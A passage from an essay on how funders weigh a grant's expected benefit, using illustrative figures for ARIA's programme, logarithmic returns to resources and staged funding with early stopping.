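A funder needs to know how much a grant raises the chance of success and what success is worth. Suppose a £60 million grant adds two percentage points to the chance of a result worth £10 billion. The expected benefit is £200 million. If the comparison with fusion cuts the added chance by two fifths, about as much as in the Bayesian example, the benefit falls to £120 million, which is still twice the cost. If the result were worth £4 billion, the benefit would fall from £80 million to £48 million,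 and the comparison would decide the matter. (These numbers are invented too.)

Small fields have an advantage in this calculation. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected benefits of work on a problem of unknown difficulty often grow with the logarithm of the resources, so each doubling adds about the same benefit. Another £59 million would double the budget of ARIA's programme but add less than 0.1% to what the world has spent on fusion. However, this rule works only when people know very little about the problem. Going from $1 million to $2 million, for example, would have done almost nothing to vaccinate the world against COVID-19. ARIA's budget also understates past effort, because the programme builds on decades of work on formal verification.

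A funder can also stop a project if its early work fails. In a discussion of the Global Priorities Project's analysis, one reader imagined an engineer who gives a bridge design a 25 per cent chance of being possible and would lower that to under 10 per cent after a set time without success. Stopping then would limit the loss to the cost of the first stage. The same reasoning supports paying early for a test of whether a world model stays accurate on a real physical system, since a bad result would save spending on everything that depends on the model's accuracy.
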